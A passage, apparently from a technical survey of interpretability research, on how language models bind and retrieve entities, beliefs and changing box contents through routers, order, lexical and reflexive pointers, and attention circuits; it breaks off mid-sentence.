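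GPT-4o-mini's answers suggest that neither route always takes priority. When the text stated a character's belief about an object's colour and the character then saw someone repaint it, the model answered with the new colour in 91% of cases. If the character didn't see the repainting, the model answered with the stated colour in 84% of cases. When the text restated the belief after a repainting the character had seen, the model answered with the stated colour every time.

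### A router at the end of the question

If believed and true colours share a slot, something else must determine which one the model reports. The researchers looked for it at the last token of the question. Their source text described a different object in a different colour, for example someone's belief that a bowl is green. They could then patch part of its final activation into the question "The cup is", which the models usually answer with the true colour, red. If the answer changed to "green", the patch carried a colour, but if it changed to "blue", the cup's believed colour, the patch carried only the instruction to report a belief.

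The answer was always "blue", never the source colour. Likewise, a patch from a text about reality changed answers to questions about belief to the true colour every time. The researchers call the subspaces that do this "routers" and tested them on 90 items per model in Qwen, Mistral and OLMo. The table shows the effect of each patch on the text about Anna's cup when the source colour is green.

| Part replaced | Question | Answer before | Answer after |
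|---|---|---|---|
| Value slot at "blue" | Anna thinks the cup is | blue | green |
| Value slot at "red" | In fact the cup is | red | green |
| Belief router at the last token | The cup is | red | blue |
| Reality router at the last token | Anna thinks the cup is | blue | red |

Belief and reality have separate routers, although they share the value slot. Using the belief router's directions to switch a question to reality, or the reality router's directions to switch one to belief, produced at most 28% of the normal effect, and close to none in Mistral and OLMo. The researchers had set 30% as the limit before they tested those two models. The two routers' subspaces are also nearly at right angles.

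The researchers also removed the routers from ordinary runs to test whether the model uses them without patching. In OLMo, removing the belief router lowered accuracy on belief questions from 96% to 0%, and removing the reality router lowered accuracy on reality questions from 100% to 2%. Removing the router for the other type of question, or a random subspace of the same size, had almost no effect. Qwen2.5-7B gave a similar result, though its accuracy started lower, at 60% on belief questions and 77% on reality questions.

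In one control, patching the belief router into a question that was already about belief should have had no effect, but it partly disrupted the answer in Qwen. The researchers attribute this to source texts that produce slightly unusual activations. The material is narrow, with only a few templates and colours, although in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a router trained on "believes" also worked for "reckons" and "is convinced".

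Separate components for belief and fact also appear when the fact comes from the model's training and not from the prompt. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang et al., 2026) describes a system of AI agents that carries out interpretability research. One of the system's experiments used claims such as James's belief that the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles. In Pythia-1B, switching off one attention head in layer 4 lowered accuracy on what James believes from 86% to 34%, with little effect on questions about the real location. Switching off three later heads lowered accuracy on the real location from 78% to 21%, and the model then always answered questions about James's belief correctly. Each question had two possible answers, so in both cases the model mostly gave the other one. In larger models, the heads for the factual answer were more numerous and harder to isolate.

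### Pictures, dreams and hypotheticals

Belief is only one context in which an object can differ from reality. The cup may be green in a painting, a dream or the past. Linguists who study formal meaning usually treat these contexts separately because they follow different logical rules. The linguist Gilles Fauconnier instead proposed that they are all "mental spaces", which language builds by the same operation. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) asked which view better fits a language model.

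They studied Qwen2.5-3B, Pythia-2.8B and Falcon3-3B with texts that give a cup one colour in reality and another in one of nine contexts, including paintings, films, beliefs, dreams and hypothetical situations. They trained a router of eight directions on one context, such as "if things were different", and applied it unchanged to others. Random subspaces also changed many answers in this test, so they measured success against that baseline:

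transfer index = (changes in the other context − changes with a random subspace) / (changes in the router's own context − changes with a random subspace)

If the router changes 100% of answers in its own context and 83% in another, and a random subspace changes 35%, the index is 0.74. The average index was 0.73 in Qwen, 0.89 in Pythia and 0.71 in Falcon. The researchers had set 0.7 in advance as the threshold for a shared mechanism, so Qwen and Falcon passed narrowly, and some of their runs fell below it. Routers trained on paintings transferred least well. Belief was no more separate from hypothetical situations than from other contexts, although logicians regard belief as a special case.

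This sharing might seem to contradict the separate routers for belief and reality. The researchers suggest that the model could use one mechanism for contexts that depart from reality, as all of these do, and another for reality. That doesn't explain their results on combined contexts, however. For "Alice used to believe the cup was blue", the value slot was the same as for her present belief, but the routers for past and present belief had no effect on each other's questions. The researchers acknowledge that training a router to tell two contexts apart isolates whatever differs between them, which may make the routers look more separate than they are.

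In another experiment, the value a model reported was separable from the value it used in reasoning. The prompt gave an object's colour and a rule that blue and green objects go to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. In Qwen2.5-3B, patching one subspace at the colour word always changed the reported colour but never the recipient. Patching another always changed the recipient and also changed the reported colour in 32% of cases. The separation was weaker in Falcon. A patch that changes what a model reports about a belief may therefore leave its inferences from that belief unchanged.

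The two July papers are not independent evidence. They have the same three authors, are dated three days apart, use the same method and similar sentences, and cite each other's results. Their findings are also in tension on model size. The belief paper reports that Qwen2.5-3B can't reliably keep a belief apart from a conflicting fact, yet all the evidence for transfer between contexts comes from models of about that size.

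### Outdated photographs and copied lists

A photograph can also be out of date. If someone photographs a food truck on Elm Avenue and the truck then moves to Juniper Lane, the photograph still shows it on Elm Avenue. Psychologists use outdated photographs as a control for false-belief tests because they have the same structure but involve no mind. In people, one region of the brain responds more strongly to false beliefs than to outdated photographs.

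Sahin and colleagues looked for such a difference in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and repeated some analyses in Gemma-2-27B-it. They compared stories about what Alice believes with stories about photographs and with short Python programs. In Python, `b = a.copy()` makes a separate list that keeps its old values when `a` changes, whereas `b = a` gives the same list a second name, so `b` changes too.

For each task, they patched the output of one attention head at a time, at the last token. In one pair of prompts, Alice misses the truck's move from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane in the first prompt and sees it move from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue in the second. The answer is Elm Avenue in both. If a head carries only the information that Alice's belief is out of date, patching its output from the first prompt into the second should push the answer towards Juniper Lane, the truck's original location in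 the second prompt. In other pairs, the two prompts had different answers but matched in whether the belief was out of date.

In Qwen, the heads that responded to outdated beliefs were mostly in layers 29 to 35, and those that responded to a change of answer were in layers 36 to 46. When both changed at once, the sum of the two separate effects had a correlation of 0.98 with the combined effect across all 1,920 heads. The heads for outdated beliefs largely matched those for outdated photographs (0.76) and copied lists (0.87).

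Similar heads could still carry different signals in each task. To check, the researchers steered 22 of the heads that responded to outdated beliefs, using directions from each task. They measured how much more these directions shifted the difference between the two answers' logits than a random direction of the same length did.

| Questions about | Directions from beliefs | From photographs | From Python |
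|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | +20.9 logits | +23.2 logits | +15.6 logits |
| Photographs, relative to their own directions | 68% | 100% | 23% |
| Python, relative to its own directions | 36% | 39% | 100% |

Reversing the directions reversed the effect on belief questions. Giving each head another head's direction left almost no effect. Every transfer between tasks differed from its random control (Wilcoxon signed-rank test on paired results, p < 10⁻¹²). The 72 to 96 prompts per task came from three story templates and one kind of program, so the test doesn't measure how far the result extends to other texts.

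In Sahin and colleagues' Python experiments, the signal seems to mark whether a question refers to the copy or the original list, not whether the two answers disagree. After only one item in the original changed, the heads' outputs distinguished the copy from the original even for questions about the unchanged items, on which the two still agreed. The outputs depended little on whether the queried item itself differed. Sahin and colleagues describe the signal slightly differently, as detecting divergence between a representation and the world.

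### One selector or two

This signal resembles the routers in that both act at the last token, change which value the model retrieves without supplying it, and are not specific to beliefs. Both also fit the proposal that a lookback then fetches the word. But the experiments varied different things. In the texts about Anna's cup, the facts stay the same and the question determines whether to report her belief or reality. In the stories about Alice, the question always concerns her belief, and the story determines whether that belief is out of date. In the case of Carol and the painters, the model must both report Carol's belief rather than reality and take account of what she missed.

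Sahin and colleagues could add a direction to favour the old value and subtract it to favour the current one, whereas Steele, Wen and Han found nearly perpendicular routers for belief and reality. These findings would conflict if both studies had found the same signal. Part of the contrast comes from the methods, since the average difference between two conditions always gives a single direction per head and could not have revealed two separate routers. But if a single direction governed both choices, the belief and reality routers should have been interchangeable, and they were not. Both results would be consistent with two signals, one for whose view to report and one for whether that view is out of date. Nobody has yet tested the routers from the Anna's cup example on the stories about Alice.

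## Retrieval by position, by content and by direct pointer

In the belief stories that Prakash and colleagues studied, the model uses an order number held at the final token as a pointer to the right drink. Those stories have only two or three characters. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Yoav Gur-Arieh, Mor Geva and Atticus Geiger, October 2025; ICLR 2026) tested longer lists. With 20 groups of related words, order determined the answer near the ends of the list, but in the middle the models relied more on the words themselves.

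### The limits of short lists

A list of two groups has no middle, and a list of three has only one group between the ends. Tests on such short lists will miss the problem if an order signal is precise at the ends and vague elsewhere. There were already hints of this problem in two earlier studies that used seven boxes, one by Dai and colleagues in 2024 and the other of fine-tuned models on the boxes task. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that order alone predicted the models' behaviour poorly in both.

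With a short list, an answer can also change in only a few ways. In the story about Carla's cup, the patch changed the answer from "coffee" to "beer". This ruled out a pointer to the name "Carla", because such a pointer would have left the answer unchanged. But the patch could not have detected a pointer to the source story's answer, "tea", because the target story doesn't contain that word.

### Three kinds of pointer

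Suppose a prompt says "Ann loves pie, Joe loves jam, Tim loves tea" and asks what Joe loves. Gur-Arieh and colleagues distinguish three mechanisms by what the final token uses as its pointer:

- The positional mechanism uses the number of the group, here 2, and retrieves the food in the second group.
- The lexical mechanism uses the word in the question, "Joe", and retrieves the food in the group that contains "Joe".
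- The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer itself and retrieves "jam" wherever it is in the list.

The reflexive mechanism finds an answer by following a pointer that the model stored earlier. The question "Who loves jam?" shows why the model might need one. "Joe" comes before "jam" in the list, so a search for "jam" would find no matching address at "Joe". Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose that the model stores a pointer to "Joe" on the token "jam" while it reads the list. When "jam" appears again in the question, the model fetches this pointer, moves it to the final token and follows it back to "Joe".

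### A pair of prompts that separates them

On an ordinary question, all three mechanisms give the same answer. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues built pairs of prompts in which the same words occur in different arrangements. With a fourth person added to the example, such a pair looks like this:

- Target: "Ann loves pie, Joe loves jam, Tim loves tea, Pete loves ale. What does Pete love?"
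- Source: "Joe loves pie, Ann loves tea, Tim loves jam, Pete loves ale. What does Ann love?"

The researchers replaced the target's final-token activation with the source's. The question in the source is about Ann, who is in the second group and loves tea.

| Mechanism | Pointer from the source | Answer in the target |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | Group 2 | jam |
| Lexical | "Ann" | pie |
| Reflexive | "tea" | tea |
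| None (the patch has no effect) | | ale |

Telling four outcomes apart requires four different foods, so a list of two or three groups is too short. The main experiments used lists of 20 groups, and each pointer could lead to any of them.

Because "tea" is also the correct answer to the source prompt, the patch might have carried the answer itself instead of a pointer to it. To test this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the source prompt so that its answer, for example "cod", did not occur in the target prompt. The patch should then produce "cod" only if it carries the word itself. In Gemma-2-2B, a patch at the last layer before retrieval did not make the model answer with the missing word. The same patch one layer later did, so the model does not generally suppress words that are absent from the prompt.

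The reflexive pointer also failed when the word was in the target but the researchers blocked the final token from attending to it. When neither the reflexive nor the lexical pointer had anything to match, the model relied on position and often chose a neighbouring group.

Blocking attention also showed where the pointers come from. In Gemma-2-2B, on the boxes task with prompts such as "The pen is in Box A", the researchers stopped the key word in the question from attending to its earlier occurrence and the token after it. If the answer came first in its group, as "pen" does, accuracy fell to 6%, mostly because of the blocking in layers 8 to 12. If the answer was the box, accuracy stayed at 90% even when the key word could not attend to any object or box in the list at any layer. This fits the proposal, because a reflexive pointer has to come from the list, while a lexical pointer is just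 the word in the question. An order number would also have to come from the list, so the model seems able to find most boxes without one, unless the number reached the question through other tokens.

### Shares of the three mechanisms

The experiments tested nine instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters. They tested all nine on two tasks, one about boxes and one about musicians, and tested Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B on eight others, on subjects such as laboratory experiments, transport and Python dictionaries. Except in the boxes task, each group has three elements, as in "John performed rock music on the piano", and the question can ask for any of them.

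In lists of 20 groups, the positional pointer almost completely determined the answer when it pointed to the first or last group. When it pointed to a group in the middle, the model chose exactly that group only about 20% of the time. Many of the other answers matched the lexical or reflexive pointer. The rest matched no pointer but clustered around the group the positional pointer pointed to. The 20% figure therefore understates the influence of position, because it excludes these near misses.

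Of the other two mechanisms, the reflexive one was stronger when the answer was the first element of its group, and the lexical one was stronger when the answer was the last. Both contributed when the answer was in the middle. Questions about the middle element mention the other two elements, one of which comes before the answer in the group and the other after it.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also varied the length of the list from 3 to 20 groups in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. The positional mechanism stayed strong at the ends of the list, but its effect in the middle declined as the list grew. Because longer lists contain more tokens, the researchers padded the shorter ones with neutral sentences to the same length. The results still depended mainly on the number of groups. Describing each group with one of 12 randomly chosen phrasings made no difference. The pattern held in all nine models,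 although larger Qwen models relied more on position than smaller ones.

In *How LMs Use Pointers to Bind and Retrieve Entities*, their slides on the study, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger report that accuracy stays above 98% as the number of groups grows, even though the models rely less on position. A vague order signal does little harm if another pointer leads to the right word. When the researchers used a patch to make the positional pointer agree with the lexical or reflexive one, the model consistently gave the answer both pointers indicated.

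The patch makes the pointers disagree, which doesn't happen on an ordinary question. The shares show which pointer the model follows in that conflict. They don't measure how much each mechanism contributes when all three agree.

The pointers also influence each other. The researchers fixed the positional pointer on group 6 and the reflexive pointer on group 14, then moved the lexical pointer along the list. The lexical pointer's effect increased near group 6, while the positional pointer's effect decreased. Near group 14, the reflexive pointer suppressed the lexical pointer.

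### A formula for the mixture

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the mechanisms in a causal model that gives each group's answer a logit. For group i in a list of n groups,

Yᵢ = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex[i_L] · 1(i = i_L) + w_ref[i_R] · 1(i = i_R)

σ = α(i_P/n)² + β(i_P/n) + γ

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive pointers indicate. The function 1(…) equals 1 when its condition is true and 0 otherwise, so the lexical and reflexive pointers each raise the logit of a single group. N is a normal curve centred on i_P that spreads the positional signal over neighbouring groups. Its width σ depends on the place in the list. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities.

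When σ is 1, the curve's height is 0.40 at the indicated group and 0.24 one group away. When σ is 4, the heights are 0.100 and 0.097, so the signal is weaker and barely separates the group from its neighbour. In the fitted model for questions about the middle element, σ was small at the start of the list, larger in the middle and smaller again towards the end.

For lists of 20 groups, the formula has 44 numbers to fit: one positional weight, 20 lexical weights, 20 reflexive weights and the three that determine σ. The researchers fitted them to Gemma-2-2B's behaviour on the music task. They ran 150 patches for each of the 8,000 combinations of i_P, i_L and i_R, converted the logits of the 20 possible answers into probabilities and averaged these for each combination. They used 70% of the averages for fitting and 15% for the final test.

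The reported agreement of 95% is a Jensen–Shannon similarity. If p is the predicted distribution, q is the measured one and m is the average of the two,

JSS = 1 − ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) − ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

Identical distributions score 1, and distributions with no answer in common score 0. If the formula gave all the probability to "jam" while the language model split it equally between "jam" and "tea", the score would be 0.69. The 95% therefore measures how similar the distributions are, not the share of questions that the model answers correctly or the share of single answers that the formula predicts. It also applies to averages over many prompts, which smooth out differences between individual prompts.

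The table compares the full formula with simpler versions, according to whether the answer is the first, second or third element of its group.

| Version | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| All three, with no spread of position | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Without the lexical mechanism | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive mechanism | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
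| Without the positional mechanism | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Position alone, with spread | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Position alone, all probability on one group | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

Removing the lexical mechanism has little effect when the answer is the first element, and removing the reflexive mechanism has little effect when the answer is the last. This matches the patching results. Replacing the bell curve with the directly measured positional signal raised the scores to between 0.96 and 0.98, so the curve describes the spread well.

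In the slides, Gur-Arieh and colleagues contrast the 95% with 44% for what they call the prevailing view, in which position alone selects the answer. That version scores slightly worse than spreading the probability evenly over the whole list, largely because it puts all the probability on one group. When the positional signal can spread over more than one group, position alone scores between 0.69 and 0.84. In Qwen2.5-7B on the same task, it scores between 0.78 and 0.86, compared with 0.92 to 0.94 for the full formula. Position therefore explains a good deal in both models, as long as it indicates a region of the list rather than an exact place.

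### Weak order signals in the middle

The activations show a similar pattern. Gur-Arieh and colleagues applied PCA to activations at the words in the list and trained linear probes to identify each group's position in the list. The first and last groups were easy to separate, but the middle groups overlapped, and they overlapped more in longer lists.

*Bucketing the Good Apples* reaches the same result by a different method. It repeated the positional test on Gemma-2-2B with ten groups, a task the model got right more than 98% of the time. It then took pairs of prompts and patched each into the other. Both patches produced the answer that order predicts in only 24% of pairs. An algorithm sorted the prompts by which patches had succeeded, without using the number of the group each prompt was about. The prompts for which position worked were mostly about the first, second, third and tenth groups,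 and the rest were mostly about the fourth to ninth. Group number was not the only factor, since patches between prompts selected by group number succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 98% for prompts that a classifier selected using the model's internal features.

The distances between Zhou's addresses offer a geometric explanation. In lists of eight facts, the distance between the last two addresses was 44% of the distance between the first two in Qwen, 13% in Gemma and 25% in Llama. The closer an address was to its nearest neighbour, the less often a steering vector made the model choose the intended fact. This distance accounted for 82% of the variation in steering success within models.

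Steering also became less reliable in longer lists. Its success rate fell from 76% with four facts to 34% with eight in Qwen, from 48% to 21% in Gemma and from 20% to 7% in Llama. Steering worked best for the first fact and worse towards the middle, then improved again at the last fact in eight of the nine combinations of model and list length. Replacing the whole activation with one from a run that asked about the intended fact in the same list remained effective at every length. That activation can contain lexical and reflexive pointers, whereas a vector averaged over many names and foods should contain little besides order.

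Zhou also removed facts from the end of a list and found that the earlier addresses hardly moved, so the crowding doesn't depend on what comes later. The last fact may be easier to retrieve simply because it has a neighbour on only one side.

### Filler between the groups

To approximate ordinary text, Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote 1,000 sentences that contain nothing to bind, such as "this is a known fact". They inserted up to 500 tokens of these sentences between consecutive groups, for a total of about 10,000 tokens. They report results for Gemma-2-2B on the boxes task.

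The balance between the mechanisms hardly changed until the prompt was about ten times its original length. With more filler than that, the lexical mechanism weakened, and slightly more answers matched the positional pointer or fell near it. The positional signal also became less precise. At 10,000 tokens it had almost disappeared from the first half of the list, except for the first group, but remained stronger in the second half.

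Language models often use information in the middle of a long text less well, a pattern known as "lost in the middle". Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this might happen because the lexical mechanism weakens and the positional one becomes vaguer. Vague positions alone would not explain the pattern, since the models answered almost every question correctly in lists of 20 groups without filler. The filler experiment measured how the model responded to patches, so it doesn't show that these changes cause errors on ordinary questions.

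*Lost in the Middle* (2025) attributes the pattern to the demands of training rather than to a true loss of information. Tasks that need information from far back favour the beginning of a text, tasks that need recent information favour the end, and training on both produces weak performance in the middle. The two explanations are compatible if this training leaves the order of middle items vague while the items remain available.

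### The role of a single order subspace

The order direction that Dai and colleagues found can still be part of the mechanism. But in a long list it only narrows the search to a few neighbouring groups, and the model needs something else to choose among them. If a question is about the tenth of 20 groups, someone who read only the order signal might name the ninth or eleventh, even though the model answers correctly.

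The same vagueness might have contributed to the skipped objects in Dai and colleagues' examples with seven boxes. They attribute the skips to the uneven fit between steps and clusters, and two prompts are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

A patch to the order subspace is also harder to interpret in the middle of a list. If the answer doesn't change, the subspace might contain no order information, or it might contain a correct order number that the lexical or reflexive pointer overrides. Gur-Arieh and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing the whole activation at the final token, which transfers all three pointers together. Their experiments therefore don't show which directions hold each pointer, or whether the lexical and reflexive pointers also occupy low-rank subspaces. A pointer that can stand for any name in the vocabulary might need many more directions than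 a number from 1 to 20.

The grid of entity and relation indices has not been tested this way either. Dai and colleagues (2026) observe that much of the evidence on binding comes from very short contexts. Their own stories have only three entities, so the entity index has a single middle value.

Several findings suggest that the mixture depends on how a model was built and trained. Buzeta and colleagues found that their position-based network matched words slightly more often when its training lists contained meaningless tokens. They suggest that the irregularity of natural language has a similar effect on large models during training. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) applies the three-way patching test to models that encode token position in different ways, including some that omit position encoding in a quarter of their layers. The mixture may also vary between layers of the same model. On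 a binding task in Gemma-2-2B, *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (2025) found that attention heads in early layers respond mostly to position and those in late layers more to content. Position in that study means a token's place rather than a group's number.

Tang and colleagues found that an instruction to remove an object from one box also lowers the logits of objects in other boxes, in a pattern that resembles the spread of the positional signal. They saw much less of this spread, if any, when the prompt began with two solved examples.

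## Following entities through changes of state

When a text only describes which object is in which box, the model can answer any question about a box by finding the relevant sentence. After "Swap the contents of Box 2 and Box 5", no sentence gives the new contents of Box 2, so the model has to combine the description with the swap. If no operation affects the queried box, the model can still copy the right answer from the description. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) therefore reports accuracy separately for each number of operations on the queried box.

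### From decoded states to an attention circuit

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, looked for representations of changing states in BART and T5, whose encoders read text in both directions. The texts describe beakers of coloured liquid, then give instructions to pour, drain or mix them. A linear probe on the activations at each beaker's opening description correctly predicted the final contents of about 75% of beakers, compared with 62.7% for assuming that nothing had changed.

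They also took two texts in which different beakers were drained, and patched the description of the drained beaker from one text into the other. The next instruction T5 generated was consistent with both beakers being empty in 75% of cases, compared with 38% and 29% for the two original texts.

*Entity Tracking in Language Models* (Kim and Schuster, 2023) separated the easy probe results from the hard ones. In 87.6% of cases, the beaker either kept its initial contents or ended up empty, and an instruction to drain a beaker is enough to predict that it is empty. The probe was right in 86.8% of these cases but only 3.1% of the rest. The patching experiment has a similar weakness because it only emptied beakers.

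Kim and Schuster introduced the boxes task as a replacement. Each text describes seven boxes and then gives up to 12 random operations that put an object into a box, remove one or move one. The task has no operation for emptying a box regardless of what it holds. GPT-3 and Flan-T5 mostly repeated the opening description. The GPT-3.5 model text-davinci-003 listed a box's exact contents more than 25% of the time after seven operations on it. GPT-3.5 models had trained on large amounts of code and GPT-3 mainly on text, so they suggested that training on code teaches models to track entities. Newer models do much better. On a slightly reworded version of the task, with two solved examples in the prompt, Tang and colleagues measured 91% for Llama-3.1-70B after one operation on the box and 57% after seven.

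These tests measure answers, not mechanisms. In their 2024 study of fine-tuning, Prakash and colleagues mapped a mechanism for boxes whose contents never change. They used path patching, which replaces only what one attention head passes to another, to find a circuit, a small set of heads that can do the task by itself. The circuit in Llama-7B has 72 heads in four groups, which work in this order:

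1. At the box's label in the description, heads collect information about that clause.
2. At the same label in the question, heads attend to the earlier label and copy this information.
3. At the last token, heads fetch it from the question. Most of them carry the object's position in the list, not its name.
4. Other heads at the last token use the position to attend to the object and copy the word.

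The 72-head circuit was right 66% of the time, as often as the full model, when averages replaced the outputs of all other heads. In two versions of the model fine-tuned on arithmetic, the same heads reached 72% and 73%, compared with 82% for the full models. Copying the outputs of the last group of heads from either version into the original model raised its accuracy to the fine-tuned level. Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning strengthens a mechanism the model already has. Later studies describe the same general route, but find that the signal called position is mostly order, and that models combine it with lexical and reflexive pointers in longer lists.

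### One swap under two accounts

Suppose Box K contains a kite, Box L a lamp and Box M a map, and the text then swaps the contents of K and L. A model could update its record of the boxes as it reads the swap, or it could keep the original pairs and apply the swap only when asked a question. The steps below use binding IDs 0, 1 and 2 for the three pairs.

| | Update as you read | Compute when asked |
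|---|---|---|
| After the description | K: kite, L: lamp, M: map | K: kite, L: lamp, M: map |
| After the swap | K: lamp, L: kite, M: map | The original pairs, plus the fact that K and L trade places |
| Question about K | Read "lamp" from the new record | K has ID 0, the swap turns 0 into 1, and the object with ID 1 is the lamp |
| Question about M | Read "map" from the new record | M has ID 2, the swap leaves it alone, and the object with ID 2 is the map |

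Both accounts lead to the same answers but imply different activations. A model that processes text from left to right can't change the activation at "kite" once it has processed that word, so it would have to store an updated record on later tokens.

| Test | Update as you read | Compute when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Probe after the last operation | Finds the location of every object | Finds only the contents of the queried box, once the question names it |
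| Patch at the end of the swap sentence | Changes the answers about every box whose contents differ | Transfers at most the swap itself |
| Route of the word "lamp" to the answer | Through the updated record | Straight from its mention in the description |

Computing on demand gets harder with a second swap. If L and M then swap contents, Box M ends up with the kite. To answer a question about M, the model must work backward from the latest swap, going from M to L and then from L to K. Applying the swaps in the order of the text would wrongly give the lamp, because the first swap doesn't involve M and the second leads to L.

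### Probes for the whole world and for one box

Tang and colleagues tested these accounts on texts with up to 12 operations, mainly in CodeLlama-13B. At the final "the", they compared their probes for the queried box (local probes) with two other sets. Global probes predict which of seven boxes each of the 100 objects is in, or that it is "not present". Mention probes predict only whether the text mentions an object.

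For objects that the text did mention, the global probes were right less than 30% of the time, compared with about 12% for guessing. The local probes reached nearly 90%, compared with 50% for guessing. The mention probes were also accurate, so the activation contains information about objects in other boxes, but apparently not about which box each object is in. Llama-3.1-70B gave similar results.

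The model might instead update one box at a time, storing the box's new contents on the tokens of the operation that changes it. To test this, Tang and colleagues trained probes at the box labels in each operation. Most objects are not in the box, so a probe could score high accuracy by predicting that the box is empty. The researchers therefore also reported recall, the share of objects in the box that the probes found, and precision, the share of objects the probes placed in the box that were actually there. In CodeLlama, recall was 29% and precision 13%, compared with 63% and 57% for the local probes at the final "the".

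Probes showed that a box's earlier and final contents became readable around the same layers. If the model worked through the operations one by one in successive layers after the question arrived, the earlier contents should have become readable first. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant parts of the text in parallel at the last token.

Other networks do combine changes step by step. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) trained and fine-tuned models to predict where objects end up after a series of rearrangements. The models learned one of two methods. One resembles an associative scan, which merges neighbouring rearrangements into larger ones until only one remains. The other first uses parity, a simple property of a rearrangement, to rule out some final states. Tang and colleagues suspect that their models don't combine changes step by step because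 each operation names the object it affects, so the model can often go straight to it.

The probe results have two limits. First, each probe is linear and reads a single token, so it could miss a record that the model spreads over several tokens. Second, CodeLlama did poorly on the full task. Without solved examples, it listed the exact contents of nonempty boxes in only 2% to 29% of cases, depending on the number of operations, so it may lack a complete record that a better model would have. The layer comparison avoids the second problem by using only texts the model answered correctly.

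### Adding and removing objects

CodeLlama handles single operations better, at least for the first object named, so Tang and colleagues studied these in more detail. For "Put the watch into Box 1", path patching found four groups of heads like those for the opening description. The circuits for the operation and the description share many heads in the groups at the last token, but few in the groups that link an object to its box. These linking groups still do much the same job, since each circuit worked well when its group was replaced with the other's.

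The two circuits also use similar subspaces for order. Patching the directions chosen for described objects redirected the answer just as well for added objects, and vice versa.

Adding "Remove the apple from Box 0" to a text raised the logits of most objects but raised the apple's less, so the apple fell in the ranking. It also fell, though by less, when the question was about a different box.

Tang and colleagues trained probes to detect whether each object was absent from a box, in it or removed from it. The probes detected a "remove tag" both at the object's name in the instruction and at the box label. When the researchers erased the tag at the object's name in an early layer, the model named the removed object again. Erasing it at the label did not have this effect. The tag that affects the answer therefore seems to mark the object as gone from everywhere, rather than from the specific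 box it was in.

This shortcut is harmless in the original boxes task because no two boxes hold the same object. Tang and colleagues wrote three kinds of text in which the shortcut should fail. The table shows how often the model wrongly left out the object, and how often erasing the tag in the best single layer fixed the error.

| Text | Left out, CodeLlama-13B | Left out, Llama-3.1-70B | Repaired, CodeLlama-13B | Repaired, Llama-3.1-70B |
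|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, and the text removes it from Box 0 | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 both hold a pill, and the text removes the one in Box 0 | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| The text removes the peach from Box 1, then puts it in Box 0 | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

The first row is the least clear, since removing a hat from a box that doesn't contain it makes no sense, and a reader might suspect that the box number is wrong. The second row doesn't have this problem. In the third row, Llama almost always accounted for the order of the two operations, so the tag can't permanently suppress an object in that model. It's also unclear how the tag lowers the object's ranking. When Tang and colleagues tried to redirect a removal by patching order information, they succeeded at most about 15% of the time.

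### A circuit for one swap

A swap instruction such as "Swap the contents of Box K and Box L" names no object, so a model can't track the swap through a tag on an object's name in the instruction. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) studied two Gemma and two Llama models on texts with three boxes and one swap.

They first traced information in Gemma-2-9B by patching between prompts that differ in the queried box, its swap partner or the answer. The routes they found are the ones expected if the model computes the answer on demand. Information about the two boxes influenced the answer through the swap sentence and the question, not directly from the description. Information about the answer word went straight from its place in the description to the final colon in later layers.

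Path patching then gave a circuit with up to five groups of heads. For a question about Box K after the swap with Box L, they work roughly like this:

1. Binding anchors record the identity of Box L at its label in the description.
2. Swap position transmitters pass this information along through the swap sentence.
3. Position updaters use it to attend to the right earlier box, which gives Box K its new binding.
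4. Dereferencers bring the new binding to the final colon.
5. Answer retrievers use it to attend to "lamp" and raise its logit.

Oh and Demberg used these roles from the 2024 circuit as a guide and always searched for five groups, so the number five is not a finding. After they pruned heads that contributed little, no binding anchors remained in Gemma-2-9B or Llama-3.2-3B. They suggest that other heads carry this information or that it is already present where the model needs it.

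The table shows how often the right object had the highest logit among the candidates on 300 new prompts. The circuit was tested by replacing the outputs of all heads outside it with averages.

| Model | Full model | Circuit | Random heads | Heads in circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 89% | 34% | 38 of 672 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 100% | 91% | 38% | 83 of 768 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 71% | 71% | 34% | 42 of 672 |
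| Llama-3.1-8B | 99% | 84% | 38% | 40 of 1,024 |

The circuits keep 85% to 100% of the full models' accuracy, but the right object's lead in logits is smaller. In Gemma-2-9B, the average lead fell from 8.9 in the full model to 2.8 in the circuit.

To test the dereferencers, Oh and Demberg copied only these heads' attention weights from another prompt. If that prompt lists Box L before Box K, a question about K after the swap leads to the object with ID 0 instead of ID 1. The kite has ID 0 in the original text, and the patch raised its logit by 6.8 in Gemma-2-9B. In a control where the prompts differed only in their objects, the logit of the other prompt's answer rose by 0.3, so the heads seem to select a place in the list without supplying the word. But Box K also held the kite before the swap, so a patch that merely cancelled the swap would have had the same effect. A patch pointing to the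 third box would be a stricter test.

### Binding directions in queries and keys

An attention head could select the right pair by comparing binding IDs in its queries and keys. Oh and Demberg adapted Feng and Steinhardt's exchange of IDs to test this in the dereferencers. For each head, they averaged the queries at the colon over prompts whose answer has ID i, and did the same for ID j. The difference is the direction that should change the ID the head looks for:

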